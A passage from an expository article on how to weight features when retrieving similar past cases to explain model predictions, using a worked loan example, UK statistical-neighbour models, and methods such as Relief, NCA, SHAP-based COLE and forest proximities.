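The flat maximum also helps less when only the top few cases matter. If two independent, normally distributed features have weights of 1 and 2 in one search and 2 and 1 in another, the squared distances in the two searches also correlate at 0.80, but in a large case base the searches would return different nearest cases for about one query in four. Small errors in the weights are therefore safer to ignore when predicting from a total than when showing a user the single closest case.

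The argument about overfitting is also weaker for a large case base. A lender with 1,000 loans and 20 columns has 50 loans per column, well above Dawes's range. Dawes also measured how well equal weights predict the outcome, so his results don't show whether equally weighted neighbours match what a model computes.

Dawes also reports a case in which equal weights settled an argument. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a new handgun bullet, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what mattered to them, and ballistics experts rated the bullets on stopping effectiveness, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones. The bullet chosen this way stopped people more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to injure them, and the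 city council accepted it. Equal weights can also work as a compromise when loan officers disagree about which features matter most. In Denver, though, the choice of weights had little room to go wrong, because any sensible set would have picked one of the eight bullets that no other bullet beat on both effectiveness and harm.

### Duplicate and irrelevant columns

Suppose the lender's database records missed payments in three identical columns, one each for the collections team, the regulator and the credit bureau. Equal weighting then counts any difference in missed payments three times. B, the defaulted loan, has one missed payment, so its distance from Q rises from 1.06 to √(0.09 + 0.04 + 3) = 1.77. C, a repaid loan with no missed payments, stays at 1.55 and becomes the nearest case, so the loan officer sees a repaid loan instead of a defaulted one.

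Three equally weighted copies have the same effect as one column with a weight of 3. Two copies would not have changed the order here, since B's distance would have been 1.46.

Columns that partly overlap are more common than exact copies and harder to find. If two standardised columns have a correlation of 0.9, what they share counts, on average, 1.9 times as much as a single column. Income, rent and car value could therefore give "being well off" nearly three times the influence of age, without anyone having chosen that weighting.

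Irrelevant columns also do harm, because they add random variation to the distance that can hide relevant differences. Suppose the loan table has 20 further columns with no bearing on repayment, all independent and normally distributed. After standardisation, the squared difference between two random applicants on one such column has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8. All 20 together add an average of 40 to the squared distance, with a standard deviation of √160, or about 12.6, while a difference of one missed payment adds only 1.

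The average of 40 doesn't affect the order because it applies to every stored case, but the variation around it does. For two stored cases compared with the same query, the difference between the irrelevant columns' contributions has a standard deviation of about 15.5. On the three relevant columns, B's squared distance is 1.13 and C's is 2.41, a difference of only 1.28. With random values in the other 20 columns, B would rank ahead of C only about 53% of the time. Even A, who is twenty years older than Q and has missed two payments, would rank ahead of B about one time in three.

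### When all the cases are about equally far away

Adding columns also makes the distances themselves more alike. In the example, the standard deviation of 12.6 is 32% of the average squared distance of 40. With 200 such columns it would be 10%. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general result about this. Let d be the distance between the query and a random stored case when there are m columns, and let p be any positive constant. If

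Var( dᵖ / E[dᵖ] ) → 0 as m grows,

then for every ε > 0, however small,

P( farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) × nearest distance ) → 1.

If the spread of the distances shrinks relative to their average, the nearest and farthest of a fixed number of cases end up almost equally far away. For independent normal columns and p = 2, the variance in the condition is 2/m, which shrinks to zero as m grows.

Distances can become alike even when the columns are correlated. Beyer and colleagues give an example in which all the columns are correlated and each has a larger variance than the last. The condition for this fails if every column repeats the same information, or more generally if a few underlying quantities determine all the columns. Neighbours can also remain meaningful if the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one.

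In a simulation of a million cases with independent, uniformly distributed columns, the farthest case was about ten million times as far away as the nearest when there was only one column. With ten columns, that ratio was about a million times smaller, and with 20 the farthest case was only four times as far away. When two underlying quantities generated all the columns, the distances behaved much as they do in two dimensions, however many columns there were.

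Real data usually fall in between. In a collection of about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers, 15% of queries had at least half the collection no more than three times as far away as the nearest image. That share rose to 50% when distances were compared with the tenth-nearest image instead.

A table of loans may well be closer to the second simulation than the first, because many financial columns rise and fall together. This correlation preserves the contrast between near and far cases, but it also causes double counting. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking that the nearest distance is clearly smaller than the average one. If it isn't, calling a case "the most similar past case" is misleading, because it is hardly more similar than any other.

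### Similar in what respect?

Philosophers and psychologists have raised the more basic objection that overall similarity may not exist. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this argument in 1972 in "Seven Strictures on Similarity", which appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance (2020)*. His seventh stricture is that similarity can't be measured by counting shared properties.

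Goodman treats a property as a class of things. In a world of only three loans, A, B and C, loans A and B both belong to the classes {A, B} and {A, B, C}, so they share two properties, as do A and C, and B and C. In a world of n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties. If all possible properties count equally, any two things are as similar as any other two.

So an equally weighted search can tell cases apart only because someone has left out most of their properties. Goodman considers counting only important properties, but objects that importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, a bystander may compare suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. He also says that once you specify how two things are similar, calling them "similar" adds nothing. For a loan officer, "these applicants had about the same income, age and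 payment record" is more informative than "these applicants were similar".

Goodman thinks similarity, like motion, makes sense once there is a frame of reference. In a search for similar past cases, the list of features and their weights provide that frame.

Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) tested how judgements of similarity depend on context. When one group chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria, 49% chose Sweden, 36% Hungary and 15% Poland. When Norway replaced Poland for a second group, 60% chose Hungary, 26% Norway and 14% Sweden. Tversky argued that people sort the countries into groups and give more weight to the features that separate the groups. The first four countries divide most obviously into communist and non-communist, but geography matters more when the set includes two Scandinavian countries.

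This explanation has not held up well. *Features of similarity*, an entry in the open-science group FORRT's replication atlas, lists a 2014 replication by Evers and Lakens with mixed results. They found an average effect of 4.75%, about half of Tversky's 9%. A simpler explanation is that Norway takes votes from Sweden because the two are so alike. When Evers and Lakens ruled out such effects, the remaining effect was 0.41%, which was not statistically significant.

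There is also evidence for shifting weights that doesn't depend on that experiment. Tversky found that 67% of one group thought West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were, while 70% of another group thought the two Germanys were more *different*. People seem to give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. *Similarity in Context* reports experiments in which people judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. No distance function with fixed weights can reproduce those judgments, even if the weights are unequal.

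Equal weights did reasonably well in another of Tversky's studies. He had 40 people list the features of 12 vehicles, from buses to sleds, and 48 others rate how similar each pair was. A prediction that counted every listed feature equally correlated at 0.72 with the ratings. Giving more weight to features that more people had mentioned raised the correlation to 0.87. So equal weights can come fairly close to what people mean by "similar" if people consider the features characteristic, as they did here.

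### Is equal weighting neutral?

Designers sometimes choose equal weights to avoid imposing their own opinion of what matters, but the duplicate columns show that equal weighting doesn't prevent this. A designer can produce any set of whole-number weights by copying some columns and deleting others, and still call the search equally weighted. If nobody has edited the table, the weights depend on which columns the database designer chose to include, and that person was probably thinking about billing or reporting rather than which applicants are alike.

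Equal weights can still be defended, because a search with unequal weights depends just as much on the feature list and also gives the designer weights to adjust. Someone who wants a prediction to look good could change the weights slightly until a convenient case ranks as the most similar, and few outsiders could say what is wrong with a weight of 0.83 or 1.27. If the weights are equal and the scaling method is settled, the feature list shows all the designer's choices. A loan officer can see that missed payments appear three times and ask why, without knowing how the distance is calculated.

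This is a good defence of equal weights as a rule that other people can check, but it doesn't show that the rule finds the most relevant cases. The defence also depends on someone having chosen the columns for this purpose and published them. Otherwise, equal weighting is still a choice of weights, but one that is harder to notice.

### How English councils are compared

Officials in English local government often compare a council with others like it. *Local Government Outcomes (2026)*, by the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), describes a new model for finding these "statistical neighbours". The model caps extreme values at the 1st and 99th percentiles, standardises each indicator and calculates Euclidean distances. The stated aim is that "no single contextual indicator dominates the model" and that each contributes equally. The model compares counties only with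 counties, and other types of council only with their own type.

The ministry says judgement played a part in choosing the indicators. It has published a draft list of 21 and invited comments on the model until the end of July 2026.

That judgement matters because a theme with several indicators can dominate even when no single indicator does. Eight of the 21 indicators on the list are labelled "economic", so together they account for 38% of the average squared distance between two councils, if capping and matching by type make little difference. Disability has one indicator, which accounts for just under 5%. Low income also enters more than once, through median pay, child poverty and an index of deprivation that draws on income data.

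The Department for Education instead gave each variable its own weight in its model for children's services. *Children's services statistical neighbour benchmarking model (2025)* describes how staff started with measures of demand, such as the rate of children in care, and used regression to find which of more than 270 background variables predicted them. They removed one of each strongly correlated pair, leaving 23 variables. More sophisticated methods were available, but the department kept the approach of its 2007 model because it is transparent and fairly easy to explain to non-technical users.

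Both bodies wanted a method that people could follow, but one still used unequal weights, so their difference in purpose probably matters more to the choice of weights. The education model serves one group of services with measurable demand, so the department can fit weights to that demand. MHCLG's framework covers housing, homelessness, social care, transport and more, and weights that suit one of these could be wrong for another. A lender explaining a single prediction, such as default, is more like the education department.

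### Repairs that keep the weights equal

The most useful fix is to remove irrelevant features. A designer without outcome data can ask people who know the subject, for each feature, whether they would consider two applicants less comparable if the applicants differed only in that feature. Removing a feature gives it a weight of zero, so this is still unequal weighting, but people can discuss it without any statistics.

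A designer can also remove one column at a time and see how the neighbours change. In the loan example, B stays nearest if either income or missed payments is removed. Removing age reduces C's distance to 0.4 and B's to 1.04, so C becomes nearest. Including age deserves an explicit decision because it determines whether the user sees a default or a repayment.

The Office for National Statistics does this on a larger scale. *Clustering similar local authorities and statistical nearest neighbours in the UK (2026)* describes checking correlations between indicators and removing indicators one at a time to find any with an outsized effect. The office dropped ten as a result. Its staff also look at the nearest neighbour of every area and investigate any that seem odd.

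For overlapping columns, the designer can group those that measure the same thing and give each group the same total weight. If group g has m_g columns, the distance becomes:

d(q, x) = √( Σ_g (1/m_g) Σ_{j in g} (qⱼ − xⱼ)² )

Each of the three missed-payment columns then has a weight of one-third. Together they add 1 to B's squared distance, as the single column did, and B returns to 1.06. The same formula also corrects for a category field that takes up nine one-hot columns, by giving each column a weight of one-ninth.

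Grouping features can also give them arbitrary weights. MHCLG's 21 indicators could form three groups: eight general, eight economic and five tied to particular services. Weighting the groups equally would raise the service indicators' share from 24% to 33%, and private renting would count 1.6 times as much as deprivation only because it belongs to a smaller group. Groups work best when they hold several measurements of one thing, such as a payment record. If the columns in a group are unrelated, grouping divides a large difference on one of them by the number of columns for no good reason.

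An explanation could also use several lists, each for a stated purpose. ONS publishes an economic model and a demographic model as well as an overall one. A lender could likewise show one set of cases with a similar payment record and another with similar household finances. This partly answers Goodman's objection, because the lender states in what respect the cases in each set are similar.

The designer should publish the list of features, whatever it contains, along with the scaling method and any groups. ONS releases a version of its code as well as its indicators. NHS Digital also publishes its code for finding comparable local authorities, including a settings file that lists every feature with its weight. The Chartered Institute of Public Finance and Accountancy, which sells a comparison tool with 40 measures, acknowledges in its *Nearest Neighbours Model* that the result "ultimately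 relies on the indicators and mathematical procedures used". On a loan officer's screen, a short version would be enough: "These cases are the closest in income, age and missed payments, with each counted equally."

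## Setting unequal weights from outcomes or from the model

Unequal weights can come from experts, from recorded outcomes, or from the model that made the prediction, and these sources can give different weights. If a lender's model ignores missed payments, their weight is zero when taken from the model, but may be high when taken from loan officers or past defaults. So the designer first has to decide whether "similar" cases are ones a loan officer would consider similar, ones with a similar chance of repayment, or ones the model treats similarly.

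### Asking experts

People who know a subject can often say which features matter most. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) gives the example of house prices, where location might deserve more weight than floor space. Turning such an opinion into a number is harder, because a rating like "eight out of ten" for missed payments has no definite meaning in a distance formula. A trade-off does have one, so a designer can ask a loan officer how big an age gap would make two applicants as different as one missed payment does.

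Suppose the officer says 15 years. Age has a standard deviation of 10 in the loan example, so 15 years is 1.5 standard deviations, or 2.25 when squared. If missed payments have a weight of 1, age should have a weight of 1/2.25, or 0.44. With income also at 1, B, the defaulted loan, is 1.05 from applicant Q, and C, a repaid loan, is 1.08 away. If the officer had said 16 years, the weight of age would be 0.39 and C would be nearest, at 1.02, with B still at 1.05. Hardly anyone could defend 15 years over 16, so it is worth checking how much an answer can change before a different case becomes the nearest.

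### Relief: comparing hits and misses

A lender with enough records can estimate the weights from what happened to past loans. If biased decisions affected those outcomes, they will affect the weights too. The Department for Education used regression to estimate the weights for its model of children's services, but some methods estimate weights directly from neighbouring cases.

Kenji Kira and Larry Rendell published one of these, Relief, in 1992. It raises a feature's weight when similar cases with different outcomes differ on it, and lowers the weight when similar cases with the same outcome differ on it. All features first go on a scale from 0 to 1, and all weights start at zero. The program then does the following:

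1. Pick a stored case x at random.
2. Find the nearest case with the same outcome (the "hit") and the nearest with a different outcome (the "miss").
3. Update every feature's weight: wⱼ ← wⱼ − (xⱼ − hitⱼ)² + (xⱼ − missⱼ)².
4. Repeat many times, then divide each weight by the number of cases picked.

Suppose the program picks a repaid loan. The nearest repaid loan differs from it by 0.10 in income, 0.30 in age and nothing in missed payments. The nearest default differs by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.40. The weight for income changes by −0.01 + 0.0225 = 0.0125, the weight for age by −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, and the weight for missed payments by 0.16. Over many loans, the weight of a feature with no bearing on repayment should end up near zero, because the feature differs about as much between loans with the same outcome as between loans with different outcomes. Some weights may come out negative, and the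 designer sets these to zero because a distance can't use them.

Relief doesn't account for redundancy, so three identical columns of missed payments would each get the same high weight and count three times. It also finds the hits and misses with an equally weighted search. If the table has many irrelevant columns, those neighbours may be poor matches, making the weights unreliable. Later versions address this by repeating the search with the new weights. ReliefF, a widely used extension, averages over several hits and misses so that one odd record has less influence.

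### Neighbourhood components analysis

A more direct approach is to look for the weights that make k-NN predict best. The program could predict each stored case from all the others and count the errors. This count is hard to reduce step by step, because a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on it, but occasionally swaps one neighbour for another, which can make the count jump.

Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues, in *Neighbourhood Components Analysis*, solve this by replacing the nearest neighbour with a random choice that favours near cases. Case i picks case j with probability

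pᵢⱼ = exp(−d(xᵢ, xⱼ)²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−d(xᵢ, xₖ)²)

and takes over its outcome. The chance that case i gets the right outcome is the sum of pᵢⱼ over all the cases that share its outcome. The program adds up these chances for the whole case base, and adjusts the weights a little at a time in whichever direction raises the total.

For example, suppose a repaid loan can be matched at random with one of only three other loans: two repaid ones at squared distances of 1 and 3, and a default at 2. Their probabilities of being chosen are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the chance of a correct prediction is 0.76. If new weights increase the default's squared distance to 4 and leave the others unchanged, that chance rises to 0.96.

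The full method learns a matrix that mixes the features together, as Mahalanobis distance does. With 20 features, that matrix has 210 separate entries, too many for a loan officer to interpret. Goldberger and colleagues also tried a restricted version with one weight per feature, which suits explanations better. In their tests on six datasets, averaged over 40 random splits into training and test cases, the full method was always at least as accurate as k-NN with plain Euclidean distance. They never saw it overfit. The search can stop at weights that are better than similar ones but not the best overall, so it makes sense to run it from several starting points and compare the neighbours.

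### Which outcome-based methods did best

*A Review and Empirical Evaluation of Feature Weighting Methods* (Wettschereck, Aha and Mohri, 1997) compares two families of methods. The first, which includes ReliefF, adjusts the weights according to how well k-NN predicts. The second calculates them once from a statistic, such as how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Prinn's slides of the same title list six weighting methods and plain k-NN as a control, tested on 14 datasets.

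The methods with feedback generally needed less data preparation and less training data, and they performed better when features interacted. One test used parity, where the outcome depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. Each answer is useless by itself, so a statistic computed on one feature at a time can't show which features matter. On another task, the methods without feedback did badly because they had cut a continuous feature into unsuitable intervals. According to Prinn, they did much better than plain k-NN once the intervals were corrected.

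Wettschereck and colleagues also found that when some features were useful but less important than others, graded weights tended to do better than keeping some features and dropping the rest. That applies to age in the loan example, where the designer has so far been choosing between weights of 1 and 0.

These comparisons all measured how well k-NN predicts the recorded outcome. The resulting weights suit an explanation meant to justify a prediction with evidence from past cases, but like equal weights, they contain no information about the model.

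### One set of weights from the model

To make the search depend on the model, the designer can measure how much each feature affects its predictions. Shin and colleagues, the Korean group that paired neural networks with case retrieval, used a method called sensitivity. For every training case, the program records the network's normal prediction, sets one input to zero and records the prediction again. The feature's weight is the average absolute change:

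wⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ | f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ with feature j set to zero) |

The meaning of zero depends on how the feature is scaled. If it is standardised, zero is the mean, which is a reasonable baseline. With raw data, the program would be testing the network on an applicant aged zero, and nobody knows how the network treats such a case.

Suppose the lender's model predicts the risk of default, and this procedure changes its predictions by an average of 6 percentage points for income, 2 for age and 12 for missed payments. Scaling these numbers to add up to 3, as equal weights of 1 would, gives weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 1.8. The squared distance from Q to C is then 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 2.25 + 1.8 × 0 = 0.819, so the distance is 0.90.

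| Loan | Outcome | Distance with equal weights | Distance with weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | repaid | 2.83 | 2.90 |
| B | defaulted | 1.06 | 1.38 |
| C | repaid | 1.55 | 0.90 |

C is now the nearest case, so a loan officer who is shown only one case sees a repaid loan instead of a default. C is 15 years older than Q, but age now has little weight, and both have a clean payment record.

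A loan officer can check these weights by converting them into trade-offs. One missed payment now counts as much as an age gap of about 24 years or an income gap of about 28,000, compared with 10 years and 20,000 under equal weights. The weight for missed payments is six times the weight for age, but the equivalent age gap grows only by a factor of the square root of six, because the formula squares the differences before it multiplies them by the weights.

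Shin's group compared sensitivity with three other ways of extracting weights from a network. Keane and Kenny report that sensitivity and a measure called activity seemed to do best, but the ranking varied between datasets. Weighted searches did better than unweighted ones and were less affected by noisy features.

### A separate set of weights for each query

Global weights reflect how much each feature affects the model's predictions on average. In 2004, Park and colleagues from the same Korean group found that local weights, which change from query to query, did markedly better. But they trained a network specifically to produce the weights, so their method couldn't explain an existing prediction network.

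Nugent and Cunningham had a method for that by 2005. It treats the model as something to question:

1. Take the query case and change one feature at a time, adding some noise to a number or swapping a category for another.
2. Ask the model for its prediction on each invented case.
3. Fit a linear model to these predictions, giving more influence to invented cases that are close to the query.
4. Use the absolute size of each coefficient as that feature's weight, and search the real case base.

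In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin generalised much the same idea in LIME, now one of the best-known explanation methods. LIME fits a linear model but doesn't go on to retrieve cases.

Nugent and Cunningham tried their method on a neural network that predicts blood alcohol from body weight, sex, meals, the number of units drunk and the time spent drinking. One query was a man of 73 kg who had drunk nothing. The amount drunk was the only feature that mattered near this query, since body weight has no effect on blood alcohol when someone hasn't drunk. The search returned a man of 69 kg who had also drunk nothing. For another query, a man who had drunk 9.9 units, all five features mattered, amount and time most, so a single set of global weights can't be right for both queries.

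The output also included sentences about the differences. The second man's predicted level was 26, and the case shown to him had a level of 21. The text explained that the man in that case had drunk slightly less over a longer time, both of which lowered his level. Nugent and Cunningham judged the examples convincing, but they didn't test whether the weighted search found better cases than an unweighted one.

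This method still weights features equally in step 3, which uses unweighted Euclidean distance to decide which invented cases are close. Weights based on a local slope can also mislead. Blood alcohol rises and then falls with time, so the slope is flat at the peak and time gets a weight near zero. The search could then return someone whose drinking lasted many hours longer, even though the model's predictions change a lot over that many hours.

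### Searching among attributions

Another approach is to compare what each feature contributed to the two predictions. A feature's contribution, expressed as a number, is called its attribution. SHAP values, for instance, divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. In an example from *LeafSim* (Chizzali, 2022), a model prices a used BMW at about £31,000, while the average car is about £16,000. SHAP attributes about £12,500 of the difference to the BMW's three-litre engine.

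SHAP uses a rule from game theory to share credit for a prediction among the features. It measures how the prediction changes when a feature joins each possible set of the other features, and averages the results. With 20 features there are about a million sets, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing the exact values is intractable in general. Programs therefore use approximations, or shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

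Kenny and Keane call their version of the search COLE, for "contributions oriented local explanations". The program calculates a list of feature contributions for the query and every stored case, then runs an equally weighted k-NN search on those lists. Kenny and Keane argue that contributions are closer to the model's final decision than either the feature values or the weights alone.

For a linear model, this is the same as weighting the original features. Suppose a change of one standard deviation in income, age or missed payments changes the predicted risk by 6, 2 or 12 percentage points respectively. C differs from Q by 0.4 standard deviations in income and 1.5 in age, so their contributions differ by 2.4 and 3 points, and the distance is √(2.4² + 3²) = 3.8 points. B is 12.1 points from Q and A is 24.3. An ordinary search would give the same order with weights of 36, 4 and 144, the squares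 of the three effects. Sensitivity weights use the effects without squaring them, so missed payments get a smaller share of the total weight. The sensitivity method doesn't determine which is right, but squaring has the advantage of giving the distance in points of predicted risk.

In other models, attributions can also reflect thresholds and interactions between features, so a search on attributions can separate a payment just below a fraud model's $10,000 threshold from one just above it.

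Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, work out the geometry exactly for a weighted naive Bayes classifier. This model divides each numeric feature into intervals. For each feature, it divides the share of defaulters who fall in the applicant's interval by the share of repayers who do, takes the logarithm of that ratio, and multiplies it by a weight. It then adds up the results. Suppose 30% of defaulters and 10% of repayers have missed two payments, while 40% of defaulters and 80% of repayers have missed none. With a weight of 1, missing two payments contributes log 3 = 1.10 and missing none contributes log 0.5 = −0.69, so these two applicants are 1.79 apart on that feature.

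With only two outcomes, the SHAP value of a feature in this model is its contribution minus the average contribution. The average is the same for everyone, so it cancels when the program subtracts one applicant's values from another's, just as the mean does in standardisation. The distance between two applicants' SHAP values therefore equals the distance between their contributions. Lemaire and Clérot also prove that this distance limits how far apart two predictions can be, so near neighbours must have similar predictions. Applicants with similar predictions can still be far apart, because a low income and a clean record can add up to the same risk as a high income and missed payments.

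Networks that work with images or text have no convenient table of features, so the search for similar cases can use the values in one of the network's internal layers, as in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

### Cases that end up in the same leaves

Models built from many decision trees can measure similarity without feature weights. Each tree sends a case through a series of yes/no questions until it reaches an end point, called a leaf. The original measure, which Leo Breiman introduced with random forests, is the share of trees in which two cases reach the same leaf (*Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels*, 2026). If Q and C share a leaf in 310 of 500 trees, their similarity is 0.62 and their distance is 0.38.

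The method avoids much of the work of scaling features. *Tree Space Prototypes* (2016) points out that it can handle categories and missing values, is robust to outliers, and gives the same result if a feature is rescaled in a way that preserves the order of its values. Features that the trees never split on have no influence. A feature can also matter for some cases and not for others, because different branches split on different features.

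Each tree in a random forest is trained on a random sample of the training cases and fits those cases more closely than new ones, which complicates the count. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) describes two alternatives to Breiman's measure. One uses the trees that were not trained on the case in question. The other, a newer measure called GAP, treats cases a tree was trained on differently from those it was not, in order to match the forest's divisions of the data more closely.

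Chizzali applied leaf sharing to a model trained on part of a dataset of about 100,000 used-car sales. For the BMW, the 50 most similar cars shared about 80% of their leaves with it on average, and the top ten had sold for close to the estimate. For an electric car, even the best matches shared fewer than half of their leaves with it, and they differed in brand, model and fuel. The model's errors were about three times as large for electric cars as for others. The low scores were therefore a useful sign that the estimate might be unreliable, and a list of ten neighbours without scores would not have shown this.

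LeafSim gives every tree the same weight, which Chizzali acknowledges may not be the most faithful choice for every type of model. His own model used boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so some trees can change the prediction much more than others. He reports that equal weights still gave useful results. A leaf-sharing score also can't be split into parts for income, age and missed payments, so the user must either trust the similarity or compare the records directly.

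### How often the neighbours agree with the model

Kenny and Keane tested several of these methods against equal weighting in 2019. They trained a small neural network on each of seven public datasets and measured the agreement score, which is the share of test cases on which the retrieved neighbours imply the same prediction as the network. "Perturbation" in the table is like sensitivity but changes an input by 20% instead of setting it to zero. "Connection weights" are calculated from the network's internal weights, and "local linear" is Nugent and Cunningham's method, run with LIME's code. The last three columns show COLE with attributions calculated by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), integrated gradients (IG) and DeepLIFT.

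| Dataset | Equal weights | Sensitivity | Perturbation | Connection weights | Local linear | LRP | IG | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 | 0.812 | 0.849 | 0.861 | – | 0.834 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Thyroid Disease | 0.988 | 0.985 | 0.974 | – | 0.983 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Nursery | 0.790 | 0.966 | 0.943 | – | 0.878 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adult Census | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
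| Credit default | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.936 | 0.964 | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.960 | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.947 | 0.912 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.965 | 0.983 |
| Mean | 0.911 | 0.944 | 0.949 | 0.954 | 0.933 | 0.979 | 0.987 | 0.990 |

COLE with DeepLIFT had the highest mean agreement, at 0.990 against 0.911 for equal weights. The gain varied widely between datasets. On Nursery, a dataset of nursery school applications, equally weighted neighbours contradicted the network on 21% of the test cases, and the DeepLIFT neighbours never did. On Adult Census, agreement rose only from 0.987 to 0.991.

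Unequal weights did worse than equal ones in eight of the 46 comparisons. Four of those were on Thyroid Disease, where equal weighting already scored 0.988. On Breast Cancer, sensitivity weights reduced agreement from 0.895 to 0.877. The scores on that dataset are consistent with a test set of 57 cases, a tenth of the total, which would make the difference a single patient.

Kenny and Keane conclude that local methods did better than global ones, but the advantage comes entirely from COLE. The local linear method had a lower mean than sensitivity or perturbation. The mean for connection weights is higher than both, but it covers only four datasets, on which equal weights averaged 0.947.

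The experiment favoured unequal weights in some respects. Kenny and Keane deliberately chose datasets with many features on which unweighted k-NN was relatively inaccurate, and they picked test cases to challenge it. They used a single split of each dataset. They also removed the training cases that the network misclassified. Leaving those cases in lowered agreement for every method but kept the ranking much the same.

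A more serious problem is that some of COLE's agreement with the network may be built in. For the three datasets with more than two outcomes, the program calculated each case's attributions for the class the network predicted. Cases with different predicted classes therefore had attributions for different outputs, which tends to keep them from being neighbours. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes finding neighbours with the same predicted class as an effect of the method. Because the misclassified cases had been removed, every stored case's recorded class was also the class the network predicted for it.

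The scores fit this suspicion. On those three datasets, DeepLIFT raised mean agreement from 0.863 to 1.000. On the four with two outcomes, where the network has a single output and the program never has to pick one, it raised mean agreement from 0.947 to 0.983. Kenny and Keane suggest a different reason for the larger gain on the three datasets, that the extra weights in a multi-class network's output layer help to separate the classes.

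Some agreement would be built in even with a single output. Many attribution methods, such as SHAP, produce values that add up to the prediction minus a fixed baseline, so two cases with nearly the same attributions must have nearly the same prediction. A search that ignored the features and returned the cases with the closest predicted risk would also score almost perfectly, but it might match a young applicant on a low income with a wealthy pensioner. High agreement is therefore a reasonable requirement for neighbours that are meant to reflect a model, but it can't show that the features were weighted correctly.

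### Helping an analyst to judge an alert

A different test is whether the neighbours help someone to decide if the model is right. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, by Hilde Weerts and two colleagues, compared four distances:

| What the search compares | Weights |
|---|---|
| Feature values | Equal |
| SHAP values | Equal |
| Feature values | Average size of each feature's SHAP values over the training cases |
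| Feature values | Size of each feature's SHAP value for the query |

They trained a random forest on each of four datasets, one of them real fraud data from a Dutch bank, and used it to raise alerts on new cases. A simulated analyst then used each alert's neighbours to estimate the chance that it was genuine, counting near neighbours more heavily than distant ones. In the loan example, this analyst would estimate a 49% chance of default with equal weights and 33% with weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 1.8. If the analyst ignored distance, the estimate would be one in three with either set of weights.

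Weerts and colleagues scored the analyst on how well these estimates ranked genuine alerts above false ones, averaged over searches that returned between 1 and 500 neighbours. Searching by SHAP values worked best on three of the four datasets, including the bank's. On the fourth, about customers who cancel a service, the two best methods searched by feature values, one with equal weights and the other with weights from the query's SHAP values. The researchers don't explain this exception.

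On the Adult data, the simulated analyst ranked alerts worse on average than the model's own confidence score did, whichever distance was used to find the neighbours. Simulated analysts who ignored the distances always did worst, so the screen should show how similar each case is. The simulated analysts combined cases by a fixed formula, which real analysts may not do. Four fraud analysts at the bank tried a version of the tool and rated it 5.64 out of 7 for usefulness and 5.96 for ease of use, but they didn't compare the four distances.

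These experiments are from 2019, and newer work has added little to the comparison with equal weights. Lemaire and Clérot test k-NN on twelve datasets, but all three of their distances come from the naive Bayes model, so the test can't show whether any of them is better than an equally weighted search on the original features.

### What model-based weights cost

Different attribution methods can give different weights for the same prediction, and therefore different neighbours. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) report in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that researchers routinely find such disagreements. They tested four explanation methods on 13 real and 9 artificial datasets by trying to rebuild each model's predictions from the explanations alone. SHAP did best on the real data, where features depended on each other. When features were independent, it did slightly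 worse than partial dependence, a simpler method that plots the average prediction for each value of a feature. They also found that some popular measures of explanation quality gave a deliberately damaged explanation a better score than the intact one, so a designer can't safely choose an attribution method by such scores.

The open-source library Xplique includes a version of the method called *COLE*. By default, it multiplies each input by the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. According to the documentation, this worked best in the original paper, although DeepLIFT came first in Kenny and Keane's 2019 table. A lender that uses the default should record this, because another setting may retrieve different loans.

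Correlated features are still a problem. Three identical columns of missed payments tripled the influence of missed payments under equal weighting, but with SHAP values they can cut it to a third. If the model relies equally on the three columns, SHAP splits the credit between them, and a 12-point difference becomes three differences of 4 points. Euclidean distance squares these and adds them up to 48, where a single column would have given 144. Manhattan distance avoids this, since 4 + 4 + 4 is still 12.

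Weighting by the query's own SHAP values can leave out a feature that strongly affects the prediction. A SHAP value measures how far a feature moved the prediction from the average, so a feature with an average value usually gets a SHAP value near zero. If the average income is 40,000, as in the earlier example, a linear model's SHAP value for Q's income is exactly zero. Income then gets no weight, and the search may return someone who earns 120,000, even if the model would have given Q a very different risk at that income. Comparing the SHAP values of both cases avoids this, because the high earner's large SHAP value for income differs from Q's.

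Local weights also make explanations harder to compare. Age, for example, may count heavily in choosing one applicant's similar cases and hardly at all in choosing another's. Even the distance between two people can depend on which of them is the query. According to Prinn's slides, local weights are also sensitive to noise in the training data, and using separate distance functions for different cases can obscure useful information about the features.

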